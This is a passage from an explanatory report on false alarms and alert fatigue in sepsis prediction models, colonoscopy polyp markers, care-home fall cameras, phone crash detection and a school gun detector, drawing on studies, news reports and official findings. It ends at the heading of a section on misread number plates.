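Epic replied that the Michigan team had chosen a low threshold, which would produce more false positives, as Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports. That is true, but the model already missed 67% of the cases, and a higher threshold would have missed more. It made many errors of both kinds because it didn't separate patients with sepsis from those without it very well. Its d′ is about 0.5, less than half that of the webcam that watched students' heads. The two sides also disagreed about what counts as sepsis and when it starts. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction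 tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but relied on billing codes, which he considered imprecise.

Johns Hopkins University developed another system, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), and ran it in five of its hospitals. It too learned from past patient records. When it flags a patient, a doctor or nurse can open a page in the record, see what prompted the alert and enter whether the patient has sepsis.

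| | Epic model, Michigan | TREWS, five hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Patient stays | 38,455 | 469,419 |
| Stays with sepsis | 7% | 2% |
| Stays with an alert | 18% | 7% |
| Sepsis cases missed | 67% | 18% |
| Precision | 12% | 25% |
| Alerts that staff answered | 13% (one large health system, 2023) | 89% |

The 13% figure comes from *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (Mirugwe, 2026), an opinion piece that cites a 2024 comparison of early warning scores. The Michigan validation assessed alert fatigue by the number of alerts and did not measure how staff responded to them. "Answered" also means slightly different things in each column. For TREWS it means that a clinician entered a verdict at some point. According to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, clinicians did so within an hour for 53% of alerts and within three hours for 73%. Still, the gap is too large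 for definitions to explain. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* quotes the TREWS researchers as saying that users of most such systems respond to 6–45% of alerts.

### Why clinicians answered TREWS

Judged by the records afterwards, three out of four TREWS alerts were false, but clinicians answered nearly all of them. This was sensible by the rule for answering alarms. At a precision of 25%, opening a chart is worthwhile if catching a case of sepsis is worth more than three wasted chart reviews, and it is obviously worth far more. But by the same rule, clinicians should also have answered the Epic alerts, which had a precision of 12%, or about seven wasted reviews per case caught. Precision alone therefore can't explain why they didn't.

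Doctors may ignore Epic's sepsis alerts partly because many are correct but late. Mirugwe reports that a performance score for the Epic model fell from 87% to 63% when researchers counted only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% when they counted only data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The first version of the model used antibiotic orders as an input, so it was partly detecting that a doctor was already worried. A doctor who opens such an alert learns what she already suspected, and after a few of them she has good reason to stop opening them.

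The TREWS team also changed the system because clinicians had asked for fewer speculative alerts. The version in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* waited for a sign of organ damage before alerting anyone. A doctor who opened a false alert would therefore usually find something abnormal, even if sepsis wasn't the cause. In Lees and Lee's terms, this turns a random alarm into an unnecessary one. Waiting delays the warning, and it also makes the model's measured performance look better, because organ damage is part of the definition of sepsis.

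Preparation may have mattered as well. Before each launch, the team ran the model silently to see how many alerts it would raise, explained it to staff and tried it out with a small group. The American Medical Association's *What it takes for doctors to trust AI-triggered sepsis alerts* quotes a doctor who says clinicians answered because they had come to trust the alerts. That is plausible, but the main evidence that they trusted the alerts is that they answered them. Mirugwe credits the involvement of nurses and intensive care doctors in the design, but also says that the two systems differ in too many ways to single out one cause. Nobody has tested these features one at a time.

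Clinicians answered fewer TREWS alerts after a day with many of them, so overload affected these staff too. Those who had recently answered an alert were more likely to answer the next one.

Clinicians misjudged some of the alerts they answered. Among patients who did have sepsis, they dismissed 29% of the alerts they evaluated, more often when the patient lacked the typical symptoms or was severely ill in other ways. They also confirmed sepsis in roughly a quarter of the evaluated patients whose records later didn't meet the definition. Some of those confirmations may have been right, because experts don't agree on how to identify sepsis from records. Others may reflect the same tendency that led students in the gauge experiment to believe a third of their false alerts.

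*Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* (2026) summarises a study by Adams, Henry and colleagues of 6,877 sepsis patients whom TREWS had flagged. After adjustment, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, a relative drop of 18.7%. The review cautions that prompt responses were not randomly assigned. The pattern of dismissals suggests that any bias would exaggerate the benefit. If clinicians dismissed more alerts on patients who were very ill in other ways, the slow group contained more people who were likely to die anyway, and the adjustment may not have removed all of that difference.

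*Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* (2016) describes an emergency department whose first alert, a simple set of rules, produced so many false positives that clinicians stopped paying attention. The hospital replaced it with a statistical model. To limit alert fatigue, it accepted a threshold at which the model would catch 76% of cases instead of the planned 80%.

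### Sepsis models in 2026

Epic released a second version of its model in 2022. The new version uses a more flexible type of model, and each hospital tunes it on its own past patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the first version.

Andrew Wong, who led the 2021 study, has now tested the new version with a larger team. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems just after each had installed it. They measured the model's AUC, the chance that a patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a patient without it. Guessing would give 0.5. The first version's AUC was 0.63 in the Michigan study and ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 in other tests listed in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level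 Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026). The second version's AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, and it was nearly as high when Wong and colleagues counted only the time before clinicians showed any sign of suspecting sepsis.

At Michigan, the new version would flag about 19% of patients to catch 60% of sepsis cases, whereas the old one flagged 18% to catch 33%. That is a clear improvement, though the comparison is rough because the two studies defined sepsis differently.

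Most alerts would still be false. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, precision was 13%, 20%, 25% and 26% at the four health systems. The threshold needed to do so ranged from 14 at one system to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied its neighbour's threshold could get far too many or far too few alerts. The model also can't give a reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, and between 10% and 30% of sepsis patients met the criteria before that point.

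These figures count each patient once, but the model calculates a new score every 15 minutes, so one patient can set off many alerts. If every alert is counted, staff would have to deal with between 21 and 35 alerts for each one that came within 12 hours of a real case. Wong and colleagues calculated that silencing the system for eight hours after each alert would substantially reduce the total, but the share of correct alerts would stay low because the model itself would be unchanged.

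The accuracy of sepsis alerts does not by itself show whether they save lives. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, a 2024 meta-analysis, pooled 18 studies and found that the risk of death was 19% lower with an alert system, but found no clear difference in admissions to intensive care. It covers alert systems of all kinds, so it provides little evidence about any one model.

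Randomised evidence is scarce. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (2025) found that only three of 11 studies of machine-learning alerts in emergency care had measured treatment or survival rather than accuracy alone. One was a randomised trial in Thailand, where 68% of sepsis patients in the alert group got antibiotics within an hour, compared with about 60% under usual care. The gain was modest, and faster treatment doesn't always reduce deaths.

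The most widely installed sepsis models are much better than they were in 2021, but a hospital that installs one should still expect three to seven false alerts for every patient correctly flagged. Wong and colleagues advise each hospital to check the model on its own patients and to have a nurse or a team sort the alerts before they reach other staff.

### Markers on a colonoscopy video

In a colonoscopy, a doctor or nurse passes a camera through the bowel to look for polyps, small growths that can turn into cancer. According to reviews, they miss 22–27% of adenomas, the most common pre-cancerous type. Several companies and research groups have therefore built software that analyzes the video and draws a marker around anything that looks like a polyp.

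Unlike a sepsis alert, the marker appears where the user is looking while she steers the scope. Van Berkel, Opie and colleagues (2022), in *Initial Responses to False Positives in AI-Supported Continuous Interactions*, studied the effect of a wrong marker at that moment. They took 14 ten-second clips from real procedures, and an experienced endoscopist added a circle to each by hand to imitate the software. In six clips the circle surrounded a polyp, three of them obvious and three subtle. In the other eight it surrounded bubbles, mucus, a fold in the bowel wall or a diverticulum (a small pouch in the wall), which such software often mistakes for polyps.

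Twenty-one endoscopists, including three nurses, moved through the clips with a game controller. They pushed the joystick right to play the video forwards, faster the further they pushed, and left to play it backwards. They pressed one button for a polyp and another for anything else.

When a circle appeared, people slowed down abruptly, 0.3 seconds after a false marker and 0.5 seconds after a true one. They stayed slow for longer after a true marker. False markers therefore interrupted the inspection, but people seem to have begun moving on sooner once they saw the marker was false.

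Decisions took an average of 19.4 seconds when people were right and 27.1 seconds when they were wrong. People took longest to judge mucus and were quickest with diverticula. Some needed well over a minute to dismiss a false marker. Nurses took longer (29.3 seconds) than consultants (20.1) and trainee specialists (18.3), but there were only three nurses, so this may reflect individual habits. Experience, measured by the number of colonoscopies performed, made no difference to speed.

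Participants watching the clips wrongly dismissed 14.1% of the polyps that the software had correctly circled. In a real colonoscopy, those polyps would have stayed in the patient.

Every clip in the experiment had a marker. Without some unmarked clips of bubbles and mucus, we can't tell how much of the slowing came from the circle and how much from having something odd on the screen. Wrong answers probably took longer because hard cases are both slower to judge and easier to get wrong. Participants also knew that each clip held one object to judge, whereas in a real procedure most of the bowel is normal. They saw no cases where the system missed something, so the experiment can't show whether people look less carefully where no marker appears.

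### What endoscopists thought of false markers

Participants found the markers much more useful on real polyps, but they didn't mind the false ones very much. They rated markers as significantly more intrusive on bubbles and folds than on obvious polyps, and the other differences were small. One trainee argued that an area wrongly marked as a polyp still deserves washing and a closer look, and a nurse called the software "a deterrent against lazy endoscopy".

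The same nurse also had the opposite worry that, being cautious by nature, they would spend a lot of time on normal areas to be sure that the mistake was the machine's. A consultant warned that with too many false positives, "the endoscopist will stop using the system". As a group, consultants rated the markers as less useful and more of a hindrance than trainees did.

These are first impressions after 14 short clips, and van Berkel and colleagues say that opinions may change over months of use. Participants' answers about what they would do next suggest that false markers could require more than a glance. For false markers on bubbles and for those on mucus, participants said they would wash the area 88% of the time. For those on folds, half said they would switch to enhanced imaging.

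Clinical trials give a better idea of how often false markers appear, although they count them in ways that make them look rare. Van Berkel and colleagues describe a trial by Wang and others with 1,010 patients, in which the software increased the share of patients with a detected adenoma. The trial recorded 48 persistent false alarms in 508 procedures, or about one in every 11. But the researchers counted a false alarm only if the software tracked an area continuously and the endoscopist judged that it wasn't a polyp, so brief markers didn't count. They also avoided assessing the software when the bowel wasn't fully inflated, which is when folds look most like polyps. An earlier system that caught 94% of polyps in tests had a false-positive rate of 60%.

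The 502 patients in Wang's control group were examined with a sham system that deliberately marked bubbles, folds and other things that only look like polyps. This kept the doctors from knowing which system they were using. It also means that the trial compared useful markers with useless ones, and can't show how either compares with an ordinary colonoscopy.

A trial by Repici and others did make that comparison. Doctors using the software found more adenomas, and they didn't spend significantly more time inspecting the bowel or remove significantly more harmless tissue. This suggests that false markers take up only seconds of an expert's time over a whole procedure. All the endoscopists in the trial were experts, though, and a cautious beginner might lose more time.

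### A walk, a chart review or a glance

The time a false alarm takes up differs greatly among the three systems. A nurse who answers a monitor has to leave another patient, walk to the room and walk back. A doctor who answers a sepsis alert has to stop work and read a chart, and if she believes a false alert, the patient gets unnecessary antibiotics. An endoscopist who sees a false marker usually only has to glance at a spot already on the screen.

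| System | Share of alarms that are correct | Wasted responses per useful one | What a false alarm costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor, children's ward | 1% | 99 | A walk to the bedside |
| Monitor, children's intensive care | 13% | 7 | A shorter walk, for a nurse with one or two patients |
| Epic sepsis model, first version | 12% | 7 | A chart review |
| Epic sepsis model, second version | 13–26% | 3–7 | A chart review |
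| TREWS | 25% | 3 | A chart review |

Nobody has measured a comparable precision for colonoscopy markers in ordinary use. If most of them are false, as seems likely when every brief flash is counted, endoscopists put up with them because they are easy to dismiss, like wrong highlights in email.

Glancing at a marker is quicker than walking to a bedside, but it is a less reliable check. A nurse at the bedside can examine the child and find out for certain whether anything is wrong, while an endoscopist who glances at a marker sees only the same image that produced the software's error. That is how participants came to dismiss one in seven of the polyps the software had circled.

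### Reducing the number of alarms

Hospitals can try to change how staff respond to alarms or reduce the number of alarms. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* tested the first approach by giving intensive care nurses a manual on handling alarms. A response counted as effective if the nurse checked the type of alarm, interpreted the signs and dealt with the cause or told a doctor. Ineffective responses included silencing an alarm without investigating it, answering late and ignoring the alarm. Effective responses rose from 38.9% before the manual to 46.9% after it.

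The improvement was statistically significant, but there was no control group, so other changes during that time could have contributed. Nurses still dealt ineffectively with more than half of the alarms. If most alarms need no action, a hospital may not want nurses to investigate every one, because many of those checks would be unnecessary.

Bonafide's figures suggest that removing whole types of alarm would do more. On the ward, alarms for heart rate and minor rhythm disturbances made up 36% of the total, and none of those 510 alarms needed action. Every useful alarm concerned oxygen or breathing. But the sample is small for a decision like this. None of the 266 heart-rate alarms was useful, but the true rate could still be about 1%, the same as for the ward's alarms overall. A dangerous heart rate is also the kind of rare event the hospital bought the monitor to detect.

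Better information might let nurses sort some of the alarms themselves. On the ward in Bonafide's first study, most alarms about a patient's condition also sent a text message to the nurse's phone, but it gave only the room number and the word "monitor". Without knowing which measurement had set off the alarm or how far out of range it was, a nurse away from the room couldn't tell a loose sensor from a failing heart. The later study's response times for lethal rhythms, 1.2 minutes against 10.4, show how much faster nurses come when they have reason to believe an alarm.

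## Fall-detecting cameras in two Australian care homes

From March 2021 to March 2022, two care homes in South Australia used software that analysed pictures and sound and alerted staff when it detected what looked like a fall. Staff couldn't tell from an alert whether anything was really wrong, and more than 12,000 of the alerts were false. By the end, staff were leaving some alerts unanswered, including at least one for a resident who really had fallen.

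### Why the state wanted cameras

InDaily's *Thousands of false alerts in 'botched' aged care CCTV trial* traces the trial to 2015, when a resident's daughter hid a camera in an Adelaide nursing home and caught a carer abusing the resident. Neglect at Oakden, a state-run facility, then became a national scandal, and the federal government set up a royal commission on aged care. South Australia's health minister, Stephen Wade, told the state's parliament that the government was pursuing the trial "in the shadow of Oakden" (South Australian Hansard, *Aged-Care CCTV Trial*, 2020).

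The trial got off to a poor start. According to South Australian Hansard, Frank Pangallo, an upper house member who had campaigned for cameras, told parliament that the government had cut the trial from at least five homes to two, and that Care Protect, an experienced British-style monitoring firm, had pulled out over its intellectual property. A local company, Sturdie Trade Services, took over. One of the two sites, Northgate House, is a specialist mental health service, according to SA Health, the state health department. The software was hard to test there because residents who move around a lot or often call out loudly set off more alerts.

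### From the camera to the carer

The company put cameras and microphones in common areas and bedrooms, and switched on the bedroom devices only with consent, which 41 of the 57 residents or their guardians gave. The software looked for falls, calls for help, screams and a category called "assist". That category was originally called "violence", until staff objected that the alerts implied they were abusing residents.

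When the software detected one of the four, it sent a text message to an off-site monitoring centre, which phoned the home. Ron Alalouff, writing for the security trade site IFSEC Insider, reports that the centre's operators did not view any footage. They therefore couldn't weed out false alerts, and the extra step delayed the message. The system saved footage from 90 seconds before each event to five minutes after it, but somebody still had to go and check whether a resident was on the floor.

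### What set it off

False alarms began at once. Eight days after the first home went live, Wade told parliament that somebody flicking a bin liner had triggered the sensors, according to South Australian Hansard. Calibration took four months. Technicians turned down the microphones to allow for noisy rooms, added cameras to cover blind spots, acted out movements to train the software, and patched it to tell people from objects such as a coat over a chair.

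The system gained a new "sit fall" alert in October 2021. InnovationAus' *'Botched' aged care AI camera trial generates 12,000 false alerts* describes it as a response to the number of false alerts, but it produced a spike of new ones. Nurses and carers often drop to one knee to help a resident, and the software classified this as a fall. Crouching staff caused a high percentage of the year's false alerts.

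Mistaking kneeling staff for fallen residents could cause many false alerts because staff kneel much more often than residents fall. If staff at the two homes knelt a total of 200 times a day and the software misread one kneel in ten, that error alone would cause 20 false alerts a day, far more than the number of residents who fall.

A carer who is already kneeling beside a resident also learns nothing from an alert about that resident. Silencing the system whenever staff are in the room would prevent these alerts, but the system would then miss abuse by staff, and the trial came about after a carer abused a resident.

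### How many alerts were true

The consultancy PwC evaluated the trial for SA Health and counted over 12,000 alerts in 12 months that nobody verified as true events. That is about 33 a day across the two homes, or one every hour and a half in each. iTnews' *South Australia's aged care AI trial produced 12,000 false alarms* quotes PwC as saying that the department and the homes had expected 10 a day.

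The system also missed most actual events, detecting under 2% of them from July to December 2021 and 22% from January to March 2022. Crikey (2022) reports that the system accurately detected real falls and calls for help, which is hard to reconcile with those figures. Some of the missed events may have happened in the 16 bedrooms where the devices were off, but that can't account for miss rates of 78% or more.

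The press coverage and the government's answers to parliament don't include the number of true alerts, so the exact precision can't be calculated from them, but a generous estimate is about 2%. This assumes that all 57 residents fell 1.85 times a month, or about 1,265 times in the year. Capstick, Akhtar and colleagues found that rate among English residents at high risk of falling, in *Evaluation of Nobi Pilot, Lancashire and South Cumbria*. The estimate also assumes that the system caught 22% of falls all year, which it didn't. That would give 278 true alerts and more than 12,000 false ones. Counting true calls for help and screams would raise the estimate, and using the much lower detection rate from 2021 would lower it.

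At 2%, staff make about 43 wasted visits for each useful one. Whether the alerts are worth this depends on how much sooner they bring help, since someone would eventually have found most of these residents anyway. A few minutes may not matter after a harmless slip, but they matter a great deal to a resident with a bleed in the brain, the example Wade gave parliament.

### How the response wore down

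In the first few months, answering alerts overwhelmed staff at both homes. They told the evaluators that it took time away from caring for residents and giving out medicines. Partway through the trial they got a way to pause the alerts, and Crikey reports that they used it 18 times because there were too many. Each pause gave staff time to work but left residents without any fall detection.

Only a third of staff felt ready when the trial began, and some who joined later didn't know it was happening. By the last months, PwC wrote, staff "were no longer able to respond to every alert". At least one alert they didn't answer was for a real fall.

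### Distrust or lack of time

Chris Picton, who was health minister by the time the report came out, said it had become a case of the boy who cried wolf. That would mean staff stopped answering the alerts because they no longer believed them. PwC's wording suggests instead that staff believed some alerts might be true but had no time to check them all.

Distrust and overload affect different parts of the rule for answering alarms. Distrust lowers a carer's estimate of p, the chance that the alert is true. Overload raises C, the loss from a wasted visit, because the visit interrupts something more important. More staff would therefore help only with overload, and showing staff evidence that the alerts had become more accurate would help only with distrust.

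Most of the evidence favours overload. Staff complained about the workload from the start and said what it kept them from doing. Elizabeth Dabars, the head of the nurses' union, also says in ANMF (SA Branch)'s *12,000 false alerts in failed CCTV aged care trial* (2022) that aged-care staff were already extremely busy. She was campaigning for more staff at the time, so she had a reason to prefer this explanation, but it agrees with PwC's.

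The timing also fits poorly with distrust as the explanation. Staff left alerts unanswered in the months when the system was catching more real events than ever. If they had been judging it by its recent record, they should have become more willing to respond. But a carer who had spent the last months of 2021 answering alerts about kneeling colleagues may not have noticed the improvement, and a precision of about 2% would justify plenty of distrust even afterwards.

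Lack of time and distrust probably worked together. A carer who can't do everything will drop the task she thinks least likely to matter. Lack of time explains why something went unanswered, and distrust may explain why it was the camera alerts and not the call bells. It is also unclear how much each cause contributed when hospital nurses responded more slowly to children with noisy monitors.

Better records could show whether staff ignored alerts because they distrusted them or because they were busy. If the monitoring centre logged every phone call, and the homes logged when somebody reached the room, researchers could compare responses on quiet and busy shifts. Ignoring alerts on a quiet shift would indicate distrust. None of the accounts of the evaluation reports such a comparison, and one unanswered fall is too little evidence to tell.

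### Botched, or merely early

Picton called the trial a "botched rollout" by the previous government, which his party had just replaced. The criticism is partly political, but the trial's record supports much of it. The trial cost A$839,564 against a budget of A$785,000, according to South Australian Hansard, and afterwards the homes kept the equipment but switched it off. PwC found no evidence that the system had made care better or worse.

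iTnews reports that residents were generally unconcerned by the false alerts, and some were comforted by the extra visits. Surveys of staff and families found no great concern about the privacy or security of the footage, although the union says that many staff were uneasy about residents' dignity. Penny Pratt, speaking for the party that had run the trial, said that some residents were "over attended to", but she thought this was better than doing nothing.

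A carer who responds to a false alert has to leave someone else, and the complaints about medicines suggest that other residents were harmed as a result, even if the needless visit itself looks harmless. The alternative to the cameras was the care that the same staff were already giving.

PwC was more cautious than either politician. It hadn't assessed what the technology could do, and it thought the trial might have allowed too little time to adapt the software to a care home. It recommended more thorough testing before anyone ran such a system across a whole site. Slater (2022) called the technology unfit for purpose "at this stage" in *The Use of Surveillance and Monitoring Technology in Aged Care*, the response of an older people's organisation that had backed the trial. Slater also asked whether false alarms take staff away from care (overload) or make them complacent (distrust).

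### Later trials in England

Later trials in English care homes had both worse and better results. Cornwall Council's *Sensor based falls prevention technology pilot* covers seven homes that tried four products in 2024. Televisions and radios set off some of the sensors, and creaky floors in older buildings made others hard to install. False alerts and missed detections "eroded trust". This is more direct evidence of distrust than anything from South Australia, though the evaluators usually heard from only one staff member per home. Falls were already declining across the county, and the council concludes that any direct effect of the sensors was modest at best.

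In 2023, Lancashire and South Cumbria bought cheap radar sensors, which led to false alerts and alarm fatigue. The local health board then switched to Nobi, a ceiling lamp with optical sensors and built-in fall-detection software. It installed 800 of the lamps, mostly in the bedrooms of residents likely to fall. Capstick and colleagues published the evaluation in April 2026.

The lamps address the main faults of the Australian system. Alerts go to the staff's phones without passing through a monitoring centre. Staff can open a live view, and after a fall they can look at a short sequence of images, which makes a false alert easier to dismiss. They can also press a button to silence the lamp while they or the cleaners are in the room. Each lamp starts in a "learning mode" that records falls without alerting anyone, much as the Johns Hopkins team ran its sepsis model silently before launch.

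| | Learning mode (no alerts) | Active mode (alerts on) |
|---|---|---|
| Average time for staff to reach a resident who had fallen | 11 min | 3 min |
| Falls per resident per month, after adjustment | 1.85 | 1.28 |

In a survey, 84% of the staff who responded found it easy to respond to the alerts, and 70% said the lamps made their job easier. In South Australia, 70% had said the trial did *not* improve their ability to respond to safety events.

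The drop in response time is believable, since staff can't respond to a fall they don't know about. The drop in falls is less certain. The lamps counted the falls, and in learning mode they were still adjusting to each room. If they mistook more harmless movements for falls in those first weeks, the count would drop afterwards even if residents fell just as often. Managers also chose the residents most at risk, some of whom had probably just had an unusually bad spell and might have fallen less afterwards anyway.

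Capstick and colleagues used ambulance records, which don't depend on the lamps, to compare 57 homes that had lamps with 371 that didn't. They found that call-outs fell by about 1.5 per home per month, or 23%. This is the best evidence that the lamps helped, but the health board had picked homes with unusually many call-outs, so part of the drop could have happened anyway. The board also ran the programme and co-wrote the evaluation.

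The lamps still gave false alerts, set off by cleaners and by residents who moved an arm or a leg over the side of the bed. Some staff said the lamps missed falls, which the evaluators attributed to patchy Wi-Fi, although earlier trials had reported no missed falls.

Slater had reported a concern that staff might rely on remote monitoring and spend less time with residents. Most English staff have so far said they do as many manual checks as before, and 89% of managers hadn't reduced one-to-one supervision. One home tried going without such supervision for a high-risk resident, who wandered out of the bedroom and fell.

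## Crash and gun detectors that summon rescuers or police

False alerts in the South Australian care homes took up staff time, and the homes switched on bedroom cameras only with consent. With other detectors, much of the harm falls on dispatchers, students and drivers who didn't choose the system and can't switch it off. A skier's phone can call an emergency centre by mistake, a school camera can bring armed police, and a roadside camera can lead an officer to stop the wrong car.

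### Phones that mistook skiing for car crashes

In September 2022, Apple launched a crash detector for its newest phones and watches. Advisory Board (2023) describes it as an upgrade of less sensitive fall-detection software. According to MacRumors (2023), a device that senses what looks like a severe car crash sounds an alarm and gives the owner 20 seconds to respond. If the owner doesn't, it calls emergency services and plays the dispatcher a recorded message about a hard fall or crash.

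Skiing can produce movements that resemble a car crash. Cowboy State Daily's *Colorado 911 Centers Getting Besieged With iPhone False Alarms At Ski Resorts* (2023) reports that a skier can set off the detector by falling, or by riding a chairlift, which the device mistakes for a car, and then skiing down and stopping suddenly.

Emergency services received many false calls from Apple's crash detection during its first winter. Summit County in Colorado received 71 over the Christmas weekend, none of them emergencies, The Colorado Sun reports. In Bonner County, Idaho, unintentional calls made up nearly 30% of all emergency calls on one Saturday, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Apple watches spur 'dramatic' increase in 911 calls at Schweitzer Mountain* (2023). FOX 29's *Apple crash detection software triggers fake 911 calls* reports 155 false calls since 1 December in Cook County, Minnesota,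 which has about 5,200 residents. The sheriff estimated that they had taken nearly 30 hours, or about 12 minutes each.

Cook County has only one dispatcher on duty at a time, who also looks after any inmates, so a false call may keep someone else in trouble waiting, even though twelve minutes is not long to spend on a call that might be real.

Apple gives wearers 20 seconds to cancel a false alarm, but skiers often missed the chance. Insurance Thought Leadership's *'My Watch Thinks I'm Dead'* suggests that they wear too many clothes to hear the alarm in time. Many did not know that their phones had called anyone, according to The Denver Gazette's *Apple crash alerts from skiers frustrate 911 teams*. Trina Dummer, who ran Summit County's emergency call centre, told the paper that owners often did not answer when her staff rang back. Those who did apologised and said they were skiing.

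Dispatchers therefore had to check whether the calls were real emergencies. In Summit County, they called the phone back and then sent ski patrollers to look. Grand County's dispatchers could often tell from the call itself that there was no emergency, KUNC (2023) reports, and then didn't call back unless something else suggested trouble. The sheriff there found the calls time-consuming but said they hadn't affected operations.

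Grand County's approach is sensible if its dispatchers can tell false calls from real ones. Calling back is a weak check, because an unanswered call could mean that the skier is unconscious or that the phone is deep inside a jacket. Even after 71 false calls in a row, the share of real emergencies could be as high as about 4%, or one call in 25. At that rate, sending a patroller to look would easily pass the test for whether an alarm is worth answering.

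Apple changed the software in two updates in late 2022 and said the feature had already helped save several lives. It also sent four employees to watch Summit County's dispatchers for a day. Apple had told the county's sheriff that autumn that an update would slow the calls, but the 71 calls came at Christmas. MacRumors found it unclear whether the changes had helped. Some skiers may not have installed them, and Android Authority reports that resorts put up signs asking people to update or turn the feature off. Skiers who forget to turn it back on have no crash detection on the drive home.

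Apple didn't say in its statement what it had changed. If it raised the threshold for detecting a crash, the devices will also miss more real car crashes. Apple could instead make the detector ignore impacts on ski slopes, which a phone could recognise from its location. That would avoid missing more car crashes, but the detector would also ignore a skier who hits a tree.

### A bag of crisps at Kenwood High School

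A false crash call may send a ski patroller to someone who is fine, while a false gun alert can send police with their guns drawn.

Baltimore County, Maryland, introduced a gun detector made by Omnilert in its schools in 2023. The software searches pictures from the schools' cameras for anything that looks like a firearm. According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), trained safety staff should look at the picture and either validate the alert and notify the police, or cancel it. Principals and some others also receive the alerts, but only for information.

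On 20 October 2025, four students were waiting outside Kenwood High School after football practice. One of them, 16-year-old Taki Allen, had a bag of crisps. The school system gives this timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | The software raises an alert |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety managers and a school safety official from the police department review the alert and cancel it |
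| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

Body-camera footage shows officers approaching the students with guns drawn and then handcuffing them, according to WCBM's *Students sue Baltimore Co. schools and AI company* (2026). The officers found no gun.

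### Where the cancellation got lost

Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated and published a report in November 2025, which the Baltimore Banner quotes. Fifteen people received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police. The principal got it as a text message, opened the linked video, paused it and enlarged the image. According to the report, someone zooming in on a phone could overlook the text message cancelling the alert. The principal tried to reach the safety staff, and noticed the cancellation only after police had searched the grounds.

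The school system at first said the principal had followed protocol by going to the school's police officer, The Baltimore Banner reported that week. The system later said administrators are supposed to deal directly with the central safety staff.

The information again failed to reach the officers. Someone from the police department had helped cancel the alert, and ten police employees were on its recipient list. But the officers who drove to the school were responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon, which sounds like something a witness saw. The Inspector General also warned that the school system loses control of an alert once the police are involved, according to WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*.

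The students sued in November 2026. According to *Omnilert*, a page by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents them, the complaint alleges that reviewers at Omnilert had already looked at the picture, missed the error and passed the alert on. It also alleges that the principal then sent the school's police officer a screenshot of the original alert without checking whether it was still active, and that the officer forwarded it. The group's *Lawyers’ Committee Files Lawsuit on Behalf of Black Students Detained and Searched* (2026) adds allegations that the alert gave a 90% probability of a gun and that school officials knew the system regularly produced false alerts. The defendants may dispute any of this in court.

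If the alert did say 90%, it was probably very misleading. Staff have received thousands of alerts since 2023, and the Inspector General found that fewer than 1% required a call to the police. Unless alerts with that score were far more reliable than the rest, the 90% reflected how much the picture resembled a gun, and the chance that a student had one was much lower.

Even when fewer than 1% of alerts are correct, looking at every alert makes sense because it takes a minute or two. Sending armed officers to every alert would mean at least 99 needless armed encounters for each useful one. Such a detector is therefore usable only with a human check. At Kenwood the check worked within two minutes, but it didn't stop the police because the principal had also received the unchecked alert.

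After the students sued, Omnilert said in a statement reported by WCBM that it sends anything that could be a firearm to trained people because "missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome". It added that everyone who had received the alert also received the cancellation. The risk of missing a gun is a good reason for a low threshold, but it doesn't explain why a principal with no role in the review needs to see the picture before the reviewers have finished. Waiting until then to notify anyone else would delay a principal's warning about a real gun by a minute or two. The Inspector General recommended that the school system reconsider how many people get alerts, and that staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that they all see alerts in the same format.

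### Students, families and officials

Allen told reporters he had wondered whether the officers were going to kill him. A month later, his grandfather, Lamont Davis, said Allen had gone into therapy and avoided the benches where the police had found him. A lawyer for the four students says they all have flashbacks and nightmares and react when they see police. The students want damages and a court order barring the county and its schools from using such detectors until they have proper procedures for verifying alerts, passing on cancellations and training staff. They allege in their complaint that officials had "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts" (Griffith 2026, *Students sue Baltimore County schools*).

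The school system kept the detector. Its superintendent defended the detector in the first week, as Government Technology's *AI Monitoring Mistake at Baltimore Schools Sparks Controversy* reports, and the police called their response proportionate. The school system later retrained administrators and accepted the Inspector General's recommendations. Investigators could not confirm that administrators had attended the original training, because nobody could produce attendance logs. Omnilert expressed regret at the time of the false alarm and apologised to the students after they sued.

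Davis, whose grandson is Black, believes race played a part. The Inspector General found no bias because the software analyzes moving objects and doesn't use a person's race or gender. This reasoning is weak, because software can make more mistakes about one group without having race as an input, for instance if it handles dark skin or poor light badly. Comparing false-alert rates across groups of students would test for this, but press accounts of the report mention no such comparison. It also wouldn't show whether the principal would have called the police about white students, which Davis also questions.

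Omnilert quotes the Inspector General as saying in a radio interview, "We found that this system works 100% of the time." He can't have meant that it makes no mistakes, given how few of its alerts needed police. Gun detectors also miss guns. Gizmodo reports that an AI detector failed to spot the gun in a shooting at a Nashville school. It also gives figures for Evolv's walk-through scanners, which use a different technology. In seven months at a New York hospital, more than 85% of the scanners' alerts were false, and another 14% were set off by law enforcement officers. In a 30-day test in the city's subway, the scanners found 12 knives and no guns, and gave 118 false alarms.

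### Misread number plates in Roseville

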